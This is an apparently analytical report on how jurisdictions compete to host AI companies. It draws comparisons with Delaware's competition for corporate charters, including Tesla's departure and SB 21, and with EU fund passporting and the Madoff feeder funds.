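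Jersey's offer draws on its experience with trusts, in which one person holds property for the benefit of others. In a data trust, the trustee controls access to people's data and has a legal duty to act in their interests. Digital Jersey, the island's technology agency, has tried a data trust with cyclists who share data from sensors on their bicycle lights. The agency also promotes the island as a test site because it is small and self-contained, with fast broadband almost everywhere. Data trusts would bring work to Jersey's trustees and lawyers. They can stop an AI company from misusing the data it trains on, but they do not affect whether the finished model is dangerous.

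Milei's companies bill looks less novel beside what Cayman already offers. Since 2017, founders there have been able to set up a foundation company, which can exist without members or shareholders if it has a supervisor to oversee its directors. Blockchain projects use this structure widely. The foundation behind World, the eye-scanning identity project that Sam Altman co-founded, is a Cayman foundation company with no members. Cayman has no income tax, so its budget depends heavily on company fees. Cayman is closer than Argentina to the host in the previous section, which relied on fees and bore 1% of the harm.

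Bermuda has approached AI through its existing supervision of finance. In July 2025 the Bermuda Monetary Authority, its financial regulator, published a discussion paper on AI in finance, which proposed to hold companies' boards responsible for their AI systems and to set stricter requirements for riskier ones. Bermuda's large reinsurers do most of their business abroad and benefit from an EU decision that Bermuda's supervision is equivalent to the EU's own. An AI scandal could endanger this business, which is a much bigger source of income than AI licences. Bermuda therefore has a strong reason to be careful, which a jurisdiction without a comparable industry would lack.

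Singapore has the most developed version of the offer. It has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks and on AI Verify, a testing toolkit that its government launched in 2022. A company can use the toolkit to show customers how its system performs. The toolkit's publishers say that it sets no ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a system tested with it is safe. Singapore has also mapped its framework onto the one from the US standards institute NIST, so a company can do the work once for both. Singapore would gain regional headquarters, skilled jobs, and some influence over how other countries test AI.

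Malta began competing for AI firms early. In 2018 it created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority to certify blockchain systems and other new technology, and its 2019 strategy promised a national AI certification programme aimed at making the country an "ultimate AI launchpad". The EU AI Act has since removed most of Malta's freedom to compete on rules, but Malta can still offer firms a convenient authority inside the EU. This may be worth more than loose rules on an island outside the EU, because a valid certificate from one member state counts in all of them.

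### Power and borrowed law in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia compete for AI firms mainly by offering money, energy and permission to build quickly. In May 2025 OpenAI, the Emirati company G42 and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Emirates would gain an industry to replace oil and early access to advanced chips.

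Some of the jurisdictions bidding for AI firms also regulate AI. Since 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre has regulated autonomous systems that process personal data. Operators must tell people about such a system, and those who use one for high-risk processing face further duties. The centre is a free zone with its own commercial law and courts, so a company can choose between legal systems without leaving the Emirates.

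Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation in April 2025. The draft would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under foreign law. A foreign state could have a data centre for its own use, much like an embassy. An operator could run one for other customers under an agreement with that state. A cloud provider could also host customers' content under the law of a foreign country that the Saudi cabinet had approved.

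Most jurisdiction shoppers choose a place for its law, but under the Saudi draft they would come for the electricity and remain under their own law. Saudi Arabia would gain data centres while conceding that foreign customers might not trust its courts with their data. Whether this lowers protection depends on which country's law the customer brings. Data law is also only part of the question, because training a model in Riyadh under French data law does not make the model safer.

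### Where AI companies have their legal homes

| Company | Legal home | Main offices | A major computing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | Abilene, Texas |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | New Carlisle, Indiana |
| xAI | Nevada | San Francisco Bay Area | Memphis, Tennessee |

All three companies already keep their legal home, staff and computers in different places, much like the hypothetical Tern. None chose an offshore island as its legal home, and AI rules have had little to do with these choices.

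OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California both had authority over the change, because the parent was a Delaware charity with assets in California. Delaware's attorney general set conditions, including that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. California's attorney general obtained a commitment that OpenAI would remain in the state.

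OpenAI's legal seat in Delaware therefore gave a public official some influence over safety, although Delaware's company law has no rules for AI models. The official had this influence only because OpenAI began as a charity, since an ordinary company doesn't need the official's permission to reorganise.

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since its start in 2021. It voluntarily created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a share of the board that was to grow to a majority. The founders used Delaware's flexible law to bind themselves more tightly than the law required. A company that wants outsiders to believe its promises has a reason to choose a jurisdiction that makes them enforceable.

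xAI began in Nevada in 2023, also as a public benefit corporation. According to CNBC, it had dropped that status by May 2024. Nobody had to move for this to happen, which is a useful warning against judging a company's commitments by its address. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, bought xAI in February 2026, so the choice of legal home now rests partly with the parent.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

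Altman's remark was about giving up a market rather than moving the company, and OpenAI had no head office in Europe. Lawmakers were still negotiating the Act when he spoke, so the remark could have influenced its wording.

In February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary took over responsibility for the data of users in most of Europe. Under EU data protection law, this made the Irish regulator OpenAI's lead supervisor. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies had already captured that regulator. Ireland also has a large technology workforce and many American companies, so OpenAI may have had several reasons to go there. It needed only one subsidiary to get this supervisor, and its headquarters stayed in San Francisco.

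In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any plan to leave. After the settlement in October, Altman wrote that the company had told California's attorney general it would not threaten to leave. The report and the denial can both be true, since executives may discuss a move without planning one. Moving would have achieved little, because the attorney general could still have claimed authority over charitable assets that had built up in the state.

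Companies sometimes withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Europeans lost access to the models, but Meta did not have to relocate any staff. Withholding one product costs a company much less than leaving Europe, so it is a more believable threat.

### Moving computers

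Data centres provide more examples of real movement, but most of these moves are about getting power and building quickly. In 2024, xAI built its first large data centre in an old appliance factory in Memphis within a few months. It brought in gas turbines because the grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time. Local groups complained that xAI ran many of the turbines without air-pollution permits, and the county later approved 15 of them.

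For a second site nearby, xAI put turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators let temporary turbines run for up to a year without a permit. This comes close to the textbook case of a company using a border to get a lighter rule. But the site had other advantages, including a disused power plant, so it is hard to say how much the permit rule mattered. The rule concerned air pollution, which affects people on both sides of the state line.

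There is no comparable case of a company moving its computers to escape a safety rule for AI models. Few governments have had such rules for long, and the most important one, the EU AI Act, doesn't depend on where a model is trained. The absence of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies wouldn't move. A binding limit on training itself would be a much better test, because a company could escape it by training elsewhere.

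### Manus leaves China

Manus is the best example of an AI company that moved staff abroad. In March 2025 its Chinese founders launched an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. The American investment firm Benchmark led a funding round soon afterwards, and the US Treasury asked questions about the deal under new rules on American investment in Chinese AI. That summer Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. Chinese media reported that it took about 40 core technical staff from its workforce of some 120 in China and dismissed most of the others.

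Manus needed American investors, American models and customers outside China, and being a Chinese company made all of these harder to get. It wasn't looking for lax safety rules. Singapore helped because Americans trusted it. This advantage looks more like the credibility the islands offer than like what Milei offers, although it was political and didn't depend on any test of the product.

At the end of December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry announced in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo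 it.

So a company of this kind can move in a few months, but its former host may still have power over it. China had power over Manus because its founders were Chinese citizens and had first developed its technology in China. Other large countries can use export controls in the same way against companies that leave. Small jurisdictions usually lack such power, so a company that leaves one is more likely to escape its control.

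### Will AI make companies easier to move?

If AI comes to do most of a company's work, as the Argentine bill anticipates, moving could become much cheaper. Suppose that Tern employs 500 people, that relocating each one costs 0.1, and that a laxer host would save it 8 a year. The move costs 50 and takes more than six years to pay for itself. If AI takes over the work of 450 of those people, Tern has only 50 to move, so the cost falls to 5 and Tern recovers it in less than eight months.

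This is a serious argument, and the Manus case supports it, since moving 40 people was enough to relocate the company to another country. But the 50 people who remain at Tern are likely to be the hardest to replace, and if a few of them refuse to leave San Francisco, the saving may disappear. A founder who raises billions of dollars also needs investors to agree to the choice of legal seat, and Tern's investors would have to trust the courts of its new home.

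As AI improves, a company spends less on salaries and more on computing, so its need for power and chips makes it harder to move. It can't take a data centre with it to an island. Tern could move only its registration and staff and leave its computers where they are, or rent computing from someone else, but the jurisdiction where the computers run would still have leverage over it.

It is even harder for a company to leave its customers behind. An automated company in Buenos Aires that sells in Paris faces the same EU rules as one with a thousand employees in San Francisco. Cheaper relocation therefore weakens rules based on a company's legal seat much more than rules based on where it sells. It also makes a company's threat to leave more believable, even if the company never goes.

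Automation would also change what hosts compete for. A company with no employees gives its host no wages to tax and no political credit for creating jobs, leaving only fees, corporate tax and the rent on land and power. The fees might not be worth much trouble to a large country, but they could pay for the schools in a territory of 70,000 people.

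## What does competition for company charters show?

Delaware, with about a million people, is the best-documented example of a government that relies on company fees for part of its revenue. A US company may incorporate in any state, regardless of where its offices are, and the law of the state it chooses then governs its internal affairs. Kahan and Kamar (2002) write in *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* that the choice affects how disputes between directors and shareholders come out "and nothing else".

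A company can change its state of incorporation later fairly easily. It usually merges into a subsidiary it has set up in the new state. Its board has to recommend the merger and holders of a majority of the shares have to approve it, but the company doesn't have to move its offices.

Delaware collects more than $1 billion a year in franchise tax, the annual charge for being incorporated there. Jetley and Mulford report in *DExit* that the travel company TripAdvisor paid Delaware about $250,000 for 2022 and expected to pay less than $2,000 a year in Nevada. Kahan and Kamar calculated what each state would have earned in 2002 from a typical public company with $600 million in assets that did no business there. Delaware would have earned $150,000, Georgia $5,000, and every other state less than $1,000. At those rates, 1,800 such companies would have earned Delaware $270 million a year, or Georgia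 $9 million.

### Managers choose, but investors set the price

In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued in the Yale Law Journal that this income had corrupted company law. States want the fees and managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so states offer laws that make managers hard to hold to account. Cary thought Delaware had won this race to the bottom by being the most permissive state, and that no state acting alone had a reason to stop it. He wanted a federal law to set minimum standards.

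Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had the economics backwards. He argued that investors will pay less for shares in a company whose managers can rob them, so companies that need to raise money will avoid states that permit it, and those states will lose business. Winter's view became the conventional one for about two decades, according to *Corporate Law History* (2026), a survey from Southern Methodist University's Cox Corporate Governance Initiative.

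Suppose a company is worth 100 under a strict law. Under a lax law, whoever runs it can take 6 in perks and favourable deals, which wastes another 4, so the shares are worth only 90. A founder who owns the whole company is about to sell 40% of it to the public. Under the strict law, the founder receives 40 in cash and keeps shares worth 60, for a total of 100. Under the lax law, well-informed buyers pay only 36, and the founder keeps shares worth 54 and takes the 6 in perks and deals, for a total of 96. The founder therefore chooses the strict law, as Winter would predict.

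Ten years later the founder has gone, and a hired chief executive owns 1% of the shares. Moving to the lax law would cost the executive 0.1 in share value and bring 6 in perks. Lucian Bebchuk argued in the Harvard Law Review in 1992 that competition between states fails where managers can exploit this kind of conflict of interest, and where a company's choices harm outsiders. He proposed federal rules for those areas and would have left the rest to the states.

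Shareholders have to approve the move, and none would knowingly vote to lose 10. Kahan (2023), in *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited*, sets out two explanations from the race-to-the-bottom side for why they might still approve it. One is that shareholders may not understand how much they will lose. The other is that managers can choose a state that benefits shareholders just enough to win the vote. If the lax state also saves the company 11 in taxes, shareholders gain 1 by approving the move and the chief executive still gets the perks. A strict state with the same taxes would give shareholders the full 11, but managers don't put that option to a vote.

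A shareholder vote helps even less if the company is already under the lax law, because shareholders can't move it to a stricter state unless the board proposes a merger. A board under the chief executive's influence may never propose one.

Kahan finds that the two camps disagree much less than their slogans suggest. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two prominent race-to-the-top scholars, agree with Bebchuk that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from hostile takeovers and make the company less valuable. Bebchuk accepts that companies will reject a law that costs shareholders too much relative to what managers gain from it. Kahan also doubts that shareholders are still as ignorant as the race-to-the-bottom side assumed. A large fund votes on the same question at many companies, so it has good reason to study the question or hire an adviser.

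Company charters at the initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public, offer a test of Winter's mechanism. Robert Daines and Michael Klausner found that about 43% of the IPO charters they studied provided for a staggered board, which slows a hostile takeover because only some directors face election each year. Only 6% had a class of shares with extra votes, which can shut a bidder out. Staggered boards would be rare if investors paid less for shares in companies with any takeover protection, and extra-vote shares would be far more common if managers could choose whatever protections they liked. Kahan suggests that investors may pay less when the protections are strong but not when they are weak, because the effect of weak ones on value is less clear.

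### Are Delaware companies worth more?

Several older studies measured how share prices reacted when companies announced a move to another state, usually Delaware, and generally found a rise of about 1%. This gives Winter's argument limited support, because managers propose only moves they expect shareholders to approve. The studies therefore can't show what happens when managers decline to propose a move that would help shareholders, or what founders choose before an IPO.

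Daines (2001) compared companies' values directly, using Tobin's Q, the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. A company worth $120 million whose assets would cost $100 million to replace has a Q of 1.2, and good governance is one possible reason for the extra $20 million. After allowing for industry, size and growth opportunities, Daines found that Delaware companies had a higher Q. Kahan and Kamar read his results as evidence that the choice of state changes a company's value by several percent. American public companies were then worth about $16 trillion, so even 1% was $160 billion.

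Guhan Subramanian showed in 2004 that the Delaware premium had largely disappeared by the early 2000s. Robert Bartlett and Frank Partnoy argued in 2020 that researchers had been mismeasuring Q in a way that biased their results. For example, suppose two equally well-run companies each own a factory worth 100, and one has also written software worth 20 that its accounts leave out. Their market values are 100 and 120, so the company with the software seems to have a Q of 1.2, while the other has a Q of 1. If companies with a lot of unrecorded software tend to incorporate in Delaware, researchers will wrongly attribute their higher Q to the state's law.

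Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns compared returns from mergers in which a Delaware company absorbs one from another state with returns from mergers in which the reverse happens. The first kind brings the target's assets under Delaware law, so it should produce higher returns if that law is better for shareholders. They found no statistically detectable difference and concluded that Delaware adds no value compared with other states, which fits neither a race to the top nor a race to the bottom.

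Companies may not compare legal protections closely. Anderson found that a young company's choice of law firm was one of the most important influences on where it incorporated. Firms with a national practice tend to recommend Delaware, while local firms recommend the home state. Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found that start-ups with more out-of-state investors were more likely to choose Delaware, apparently because investors everywhere know its law. Delaware's popularity also makes it more useful, because more companies produce more court decisions, which make the law easier to predict. Sarath Sanga estimated that most of the growth in Delaware's market share after a series of legal changes in 1985 and 1986 came from these network benefits, although Kahan points out that other events in those years could also explain the growth.

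### Do other states compete?

Kahan and Kamar called it a myth that states compete for charters, which Cary and Winter had both assumed. Under their tax systems, states other than Delaware would have earned almost nothing from attracting more companies to incorporate there. None had copied Delaware's main asset, the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury. Most companies incorporated either in Delaware or in the state where they had their headquarters.

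Scholars disagree about why the other states held back from competing with Delaware. Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani think that competition was futile, because Delaware would quickly copy any improvement a rival made and keep its network benefits. Kahan and Kamar emphasize politics more. A new business court might require a constitutional amendment, local lawyers might oppose it, and most legislators had probably never thought seriously about the business. Kahan adds that other states had customers to win, because about half of public companies were incorporated outside Delaware, often to save tax. The disagreement matters for predictions because, if only politics held the other states back, a political change could start a race fairly suddenly.

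Nevada was the main exception. In 2002 about 250 public companies were incorporated there, some 200 of them with headquarters elsewhere, but the annual fee was only $85, so those 200 paid the state at most $17,000 a year. In 2003 Nevada raised its maximum charge to $11,100. Michal Barzuza argued in 2012 that the state had deliberately courted companies that wanted very lax law by protecting directors from liability and giving shareholders unusually weak remedies. Nevada has attracted about 6–7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state.

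Ofer Eldar examined share prices around moves to Nevada between 1996 and 2013 and found small gains for some companies, mostly small and closely held ones. This suggests that lax law does not always harm shareholders. A lawsuit that a large company could easily afford might consume a small one's profits for the year, so the small company's shareholders may sensibly give up some of their right to sue.

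### Tesla leaves

Competition became much more intense after January 2024, when the Court of Chancery struck down a $56 billion pay package that Tesla had awarded its chief executive, Elon Musk, in 2018. The court treated Musk as a controlling shareholder and applied "entire fairness", the strictest test in Delaware company law. It requires the defendants to show that both the price and the process were fair to the company and its other shareholders. Tesla's board then proposed a move to Texas, shareholders approved it with 63% of the vote, and the company became a Texas corporation in June.

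Delaware's judges then made it harder for other controlling shareholders to defend deals with their own companies. Suppose someone with 60% of a company's votes sells it a building. The company can protect its other shareholders by having a committee of independent directors negotiate the price, by letting the other shareholders vote on the deal, or by doing both. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match, the Delaware Supreme Court held that only a deal with both protections would escape the entire-fairness test. A company that used just one could shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but would probably still face a long and costly lawsuit.

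Leaving Delaware also became legally risky for a time. TripAdvisor's controlling shareholder, Greg Maffei, held about 43% of the votes and pushed through a move to Nevada in 2023 with little support from other shareholders. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery allowed a lawsuit over the move to proceed under the entire-fairness test. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, ruling that courts should generally defer to directors who decide to move a company with no particular lawsuit or deal in mind.

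By then Delaware had a new governor, Matt Meyer. After Meta disclosed that it might move to another state, Meyer had a panel of experts draft a bill and fast-tracked it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026). Pension funds, shareholders' lawyers and scholars attacked the "billionaire's bill", but Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) passed the state Senate 20–0 and the House 32–7, and became law on 25 March 2025.

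SB 21 replaced the Match rule. In the building example, approval by either the committee or the other shareholders is now enough to block damages, although a controlling shareholder who buys out all the others still needs both. The law also made it harder to show that someone controls a company. A person with less than a third of the votes will rarely qualify, and Musk had about 22% of Tesla's.

In May 2025 Texas and Nevada changed their laws too. A Texas company may now require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before they can sue directors on the company's behalf. At Tesla, which was worth about $582 billion when it moved, 3% would have been more than $17 billion of shares. Tesla has since adopted the threshold, according to the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Methodology* (2026). Nevada narrowed the duties that controlling shareholders owe other shareholders and let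 companies opt out of jury trials in internal disputes. Texas has had a specialised business court since September 2024, the sort of investment that Kahan and Kamar found no state making in 2002.

### The court upholds SB 21

Six weeks after SB 21 became law, Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged it. Clearway had bought an asset connected with an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million, and Rutledge said the company had overpaid. A committee of directors had approved the purchase, but the other shareholders had not voted on it. The Match rule would have left the deal open to an entire-fairness review, whereas under SB 21 the committee's approval could be enough to protect it.

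Rutledge argued that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery's power to provide remedies for disloyalty, and that the legislature had taken away part of that power. He also objected that SB 21 applied to deals made before it became law, unless someone had sued over them by 17 February 2025.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). It agreed that the legislature can't take a whole category of cases away from the Court of Chancery without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere. But SB 21 had changed only the law that the Court of Chancery applies, not which cases it can hear. That court still hears claims of disloyalty and decides whether a company really followed the required steps.

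Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, complained that the ruling leaves open what would happen if the legislature kept removing small pieces of the court's power until little remained. Charles Elson, a retired professor at the University of Delaware, thought the state had damaged its main attraction. "Our secret sauce was always that we were apolitical," he told Bloomberg. In December 2025 the same court had restored Musk's pay.

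SB 21 is probably the best evidence for Cary's theory since he published it. Delaware, which depends on company fees, weakened shareholders' protection soon after powerful managers and owners threatened to leave. Its expert judges and long-established reputation were supposed to make it the state best able to resist such pressure. Defenders of SB 21 would say that the Match rule had invited expensive lawsuits over harmless deals, so clearer rules help shareholders too. That may be true, and the speed of the change doesn't prove that the new rules are worse. But the episode does show that a credible threat of departure can change the law even if few companies have left.

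### Who left, and who stayed

Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 2024 and the start of July 2026, and five that moved in. In 2022 and 2023 together, only one left and five moved in. The 33 include very large companies such as Dell, which was worth $258 billion when it moved to Texas in June 2026. But the United States has nearly 3,600 listed companies worth more than $250 million, so at this rate Delaware would take decades to lose all its companies of this size.

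Companies with a dominant owner are the most likely to leave. Jetley and Mulford found that 10 of the first 16 to leave had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. Bebchuk's argument would predict this, since a dominant owner gains most from weaker rules on self-dealing and can often win the vote. Still, six of the 12 that left in the first half of 2026 had no shareholder that large. Shareholders can also reject a move, as they did in June 2026 when Archer Aviation, an electric aircraft developer, proposed moving to Texas and won only 31% support.

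Delaware's share of new listings appears to have dropped from about 87% historically to 61.8% in 2025. Analysis Group found a much smaller fall, to 77% in 2025, and a recovery to 87% in the first half of 2026, after excluding companies worth less than $250 million and shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Founders often choose a state years before they list, so even an accurate figure reflects past decisions more than present ones.

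Delaware companies made up only 7% of new listings by value in the first half of 2026. The share was that low almost entirely because SpaceX, xAI's Texas parent, listed at a valuation of $1.77 trillion.

Delaware's hold on established companies remains strong. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were incorporated there in 2024. Andrew Verstein reports that new incorporations of all kinds in Delaware rose by 30% in 2025. In *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026) expect the market to divide, with Delaware keeping companies that have many scattered shareholders while Nevada and Texas attract those with a dominant owner. They note that judges in the Texas business court serve only two-year terms, so it is hard to know who will interpret the law later.

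If the market divided, shareholders who want strong protection could buy shares in Delaware companies, and those who trust a particular founder could buy shares in Texas ones. That would be neither a race to the top nor a race to the bottom. But Delaware's SB 21 makes this outcome less reassuring, because the state loosened its rules for everyone to try to keep the dominant owners.

### What investors think of the moves

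If the new laws in Texas and Nevada hurt shareholders, a company's share price should fall when it announces a move there. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *The cohort-wide picture* (2026) tests this with 47 announcements, mostly of moves to Texas or Nevada. It compares each company's share price on the day of the announcement with the price predicted from the rest of the market that day. The average difference was −0.22% (p = 0.60). If the moves had no effect, an average at least that far from zero would still occur often.

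The study is evidence against a large, general penalty for moving, but it is too small to show that the choice of state doesn't matter. It could reliably detect only an average effect of about 1.1% or more, while effects in this field are typically between 0.2% and 0.5%. A loss of 0.5% would cost Dell's shareholders about $1.3 billion, and a study of this size would probably miss it.

The announcement dates are another weakness. Shares in Sonoma Pharmaceuticals fell by less than 3% when it disclosed its move. The researchers had first recorded a 37% fall because they used a date three days earlier, when the company announced a discounted sale of new shares. Other corrections changed a company's apparent gain into a loss, or the reverse. By the end of April 2026 the researchers had still not verified the dates for 30 of the 49 companies in their database, so the average could change again.

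Even a larger study with perfect dates could still miss a race to the bottom, because the differences between states can shrink as all of them get worse. Such a study compares relocating companies with the rest of the market, which includes the many companies that stay in Delaware. Suppose investors value Texas law at 2% less than Delaware's old law, and then Delaware loosens its law until the two are equally attractive. A later move to Texas would leave a company's share price unchanged, even though shareholders in both states had lost 2%.

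### Harm that no share price includes

Winter's mechanism depends on an unusual feature of company law. The people hurt by a bad law are mostly those who buy the shares, so they can pay less, refuse to buy or vote against a move. People harmed by an AI system hold no shares, so they lack this protection.

Suppose Tern moves to a host with laxer safety rules. It saves 10 in testing, and the expected harm to strangers rises by 50. Fully informed investors will mark Tern's shares up by 10 if they expect it to pay for none of that harm, and by 6 if they expect courts to make it pay for 4. The share price will fall only if they expect Tern to pay for more than 10. So when the harm falls on outsiders, accurate pricing rewards the company for choosing lax rules, and better-informed investors strengthen this incentive.

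Shareholders and victims overlap to some extent. A pension fund with shares in a wide range of companies may own part of the hospital chain whose computers Tern's model helps someone attack, and would then have a reason to object. But the fund would consider only the hospital chain's losses, because no share price reflects the harm to patients.

This is consistent with the scholarship on charters, since Bebchuk had already listed harm to outsiders among the cases in which competition between states fails. Charter competition has been fairly tolerable partly because it covers so little. Delaware's law determines who can sue the directors, while federal law and the laws of the states where a company operates cover most of the harm it might do to other people. A host jurisdiction that competed over the safety of frontier models would be setting rules on harm to outsiders, which Delaware's charters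 leave out.

The federal government can also overrule Delaware. Roe (2003), in *Delaware's Competition*, argues that the state's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government rather than from other states. On big issues the federal government takes over or threatens to, and people in Delaware know that it can. No comparable authority could overrule a country that sets lax rules for AI.

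The political lessons from Delaware apply to AI much better than the findings about share prices. A host that depends on fees will listen carefully to companies that might leave, and people with opposing interests may not be there to object. Pension funds and shareholders' lawyers knew that SB 21 would affect them and opposed it in public, but still won only seven votes. Future victims of an AI system can't organise in this way because they don't yet know that they will be harmed.

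## What does competition for investment funds show?

Investment funds are a closer parallel to AI than company charters are, because the host's officials check a product that people in other countries buy. A saver in Lyon might own shares in a fund that is legally a Luxembourg company, while a team in Boston picks its investments. The fund's legal home, or domicile, determines which law it follows and which authority supervises it. A management company runs the fund and can pay a firm elsewhere to choose what it buys. A separate depositary, usually a bank, looks after the assets and checks some of the management company's work. The saver probably never deals with any of them, since a French bank or adviser sells the shares.

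A sponsor that prefers another country's supervisor can set up its next fund there without moving any staff.

### How a fund gets its passport

The European Community created a passport for retail funds in 1985. Funds that qualify are called UCITS (undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities). They follow the same minimum rules, many of which limit risk. For example, a fund of €100 million can usually put no more than €10 million into any one company, and its holdings that each exceed €5 million can't total more than €40 million. A fund can borrow only a little, must buy back investors' shares when they ask, and needs a depositary in its home country.

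The home authority reviews the fund's rules, its manager and its choice of depositary, and has two months to decide on a complete application. Its approval is valid throughout the EU. To sell in France, a Luxembourg fund sends a notification letter and its documents to the Luxembourg authority, which checks that the file is complete and forwards it to the French authority within ten working days. The fund can start selling in France as soon as it is notified that the file has been sent. The French authority can't ask for more documents or repeat the review.

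France keeps some control over how the fund advertises and deals with its French customers. If the French authority has good grounds to think the fund is breaking the common rules, it must first take the matter to Luxembourg. If Luxembourg does too little or takes too long, France can step in, for instance by stopping further sales. It can also refer the dispute to the EU's European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). Governments are still negotiating over the power to police advertising. The Council of the EU's *Progress Report on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026) describes a compromise from the first half of the year, under which the EU would harmonise the content and format of marketing material, but host authorities could still act against it after it appears.

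### Why Luxembourg and Ireland?

European funds of all kinds held about €20.7 trillion at the end of 2023, according to the European Fund and Asset Management Association. Luxembourg's funds held about €5.3 trillion of this and Ireland's €4.1 trillion, and both amounts have grown since. The two countries have six million people between them, yet their funds held 45% of the total. Luxembourg's funds held nearly €8 million for every resident, so almost all of the investors must live elsewhere.

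In March 1988 Luxembourg became the first member state to put the UCITS directive into national law. Ireland had just opened a financial centre in Dublin with a 10% corporate tax rate. An early lead tends to last in the fund business for much the same reason as in Delaware. Lawyers, accountants and administrators who know the work gather in one place, and distributors as far away as Hong Kong and Chile learn to trust a Luxembourg prospectus.

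Tax matters too. Luxembourg doesn't tax a fund's profits, but most retail funds there pay 0.05% of their assets each year, or €500,000 for a fund of €1 billion. Ireland has a more favourable tax treaty with the United States, so an Irish fund that holds American shares generally loses 15% of the dividends to US tax, while a Luxembourg fund generally loses 30%. If the shares pay dividends of 1.3% a year, the difference is worth almost 0.2% of the fund's assets annually. That is a big advantage for an index fund, which may charge its investors less than 0.1%, and it helps explain why so many index funds are Irish.

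Leniency is the hardest explanation to test. If it were the main attraction, an even more lenient country with the same passport should have taken much of the business. Malta has had the passport since 2004, along with low taxes and English-speaking lawyers, but its funds hold only a tiny fraction of what Luxembourg's do. Luxembourg's leniency may still matter, since a country can attract funds with its expertise and then keep them by being lenient. But Malta's record suggests that leniency attracts little business without the other advantages.

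Econometric research has mostly measured what is associated with a fund's domicile rather than why sponsors choose it. Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Peter Tufano compared the fees of 46,580 fund share classes on sale in 18 countries in 2002. They controlled for the size of the fund, its sponsor and what it invested in. Funds sold across borders charged more, as did funds from certain offshore domiciles, and fees were lower in countries that protected investors well. But a fund that sells in ten countries has more distributors to pay, so its domicile may not explain all of the difference. An earlier study of 56 countries by the same three economists found larger fund industries where the law protected fund investors better, which is some evidence for a race to the top.

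The best statistical evidence on leniency itself comes from banks. Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma studied lending from 26 countries to about 120 others and found that banks moved money towards places with fewer regulations. The effect was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well. AI companies might behave the same way, in which case a respected jurisdiction that loosens one important rule would be a bigger concern than an obscure one with no rules.

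An established host also has more to lose from a scandal than a newcomer does. Suppose that quick, careless approvals bring Luxembourg another €10 billion in funds, which pay it €5 million a year at the 0.05% rate. If one of them turns out to be a fraud and the scandal drives away 1% of the €5.3 trillion already there, Luxembourg loses about €26 million a year. A newcomer with no existing funds would gain the same €5 million and risk very little. A scandal may not drive away that much money, but Luxembourg has had one that provides some evidence.

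### The Luxembourg funds that fed Madoff

Bernard Madoff's firm in New York told its clients that it bought shares in large American companies and used options to protect against losses. It actually bought almost nothing and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. Feeder funds collected money from people around the world and passed it to the firm. Several of them were European retail funds with a passport.

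The best known feeder fund is Luxalpha, which Luxembourg approved as a UCITS in 2004. On paper it had about $1.4 billion when the police arrested Madoff in December 2008. The Luxembourg arm of the Swiss bank UBS was its depositary, and other UBS companies helped to run it. Herald (Lux) in Luxembourg and Thema International in Ireland were also feeders, and both had HSBC depositaries.

The passport's safeguards rely on the manager and the holder of the assets being different people, so that each can check the other. At Luxalpha, UBS let Madoff's firm hold the assets on its behalf. The same firm chose the investments, carried out the supposed trades and issued the statements that were meant to prove them. The rules on spreading risk did not help, because the portfolio Madoff invented was diversified.

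European law at the time required the depositary to keep the assets safe and to check that the fund followed its own rules when it issued shares and calculated their value. The depositary remained liable if it passed the assets to someone else, but only for an "unjustifiable failure" to do its job. The directive didn't spell out what safekeeping involved, so it was unclear whether the depositary had to return whatever went missing or only had to choose a reputable firm and monitor it reasonably.

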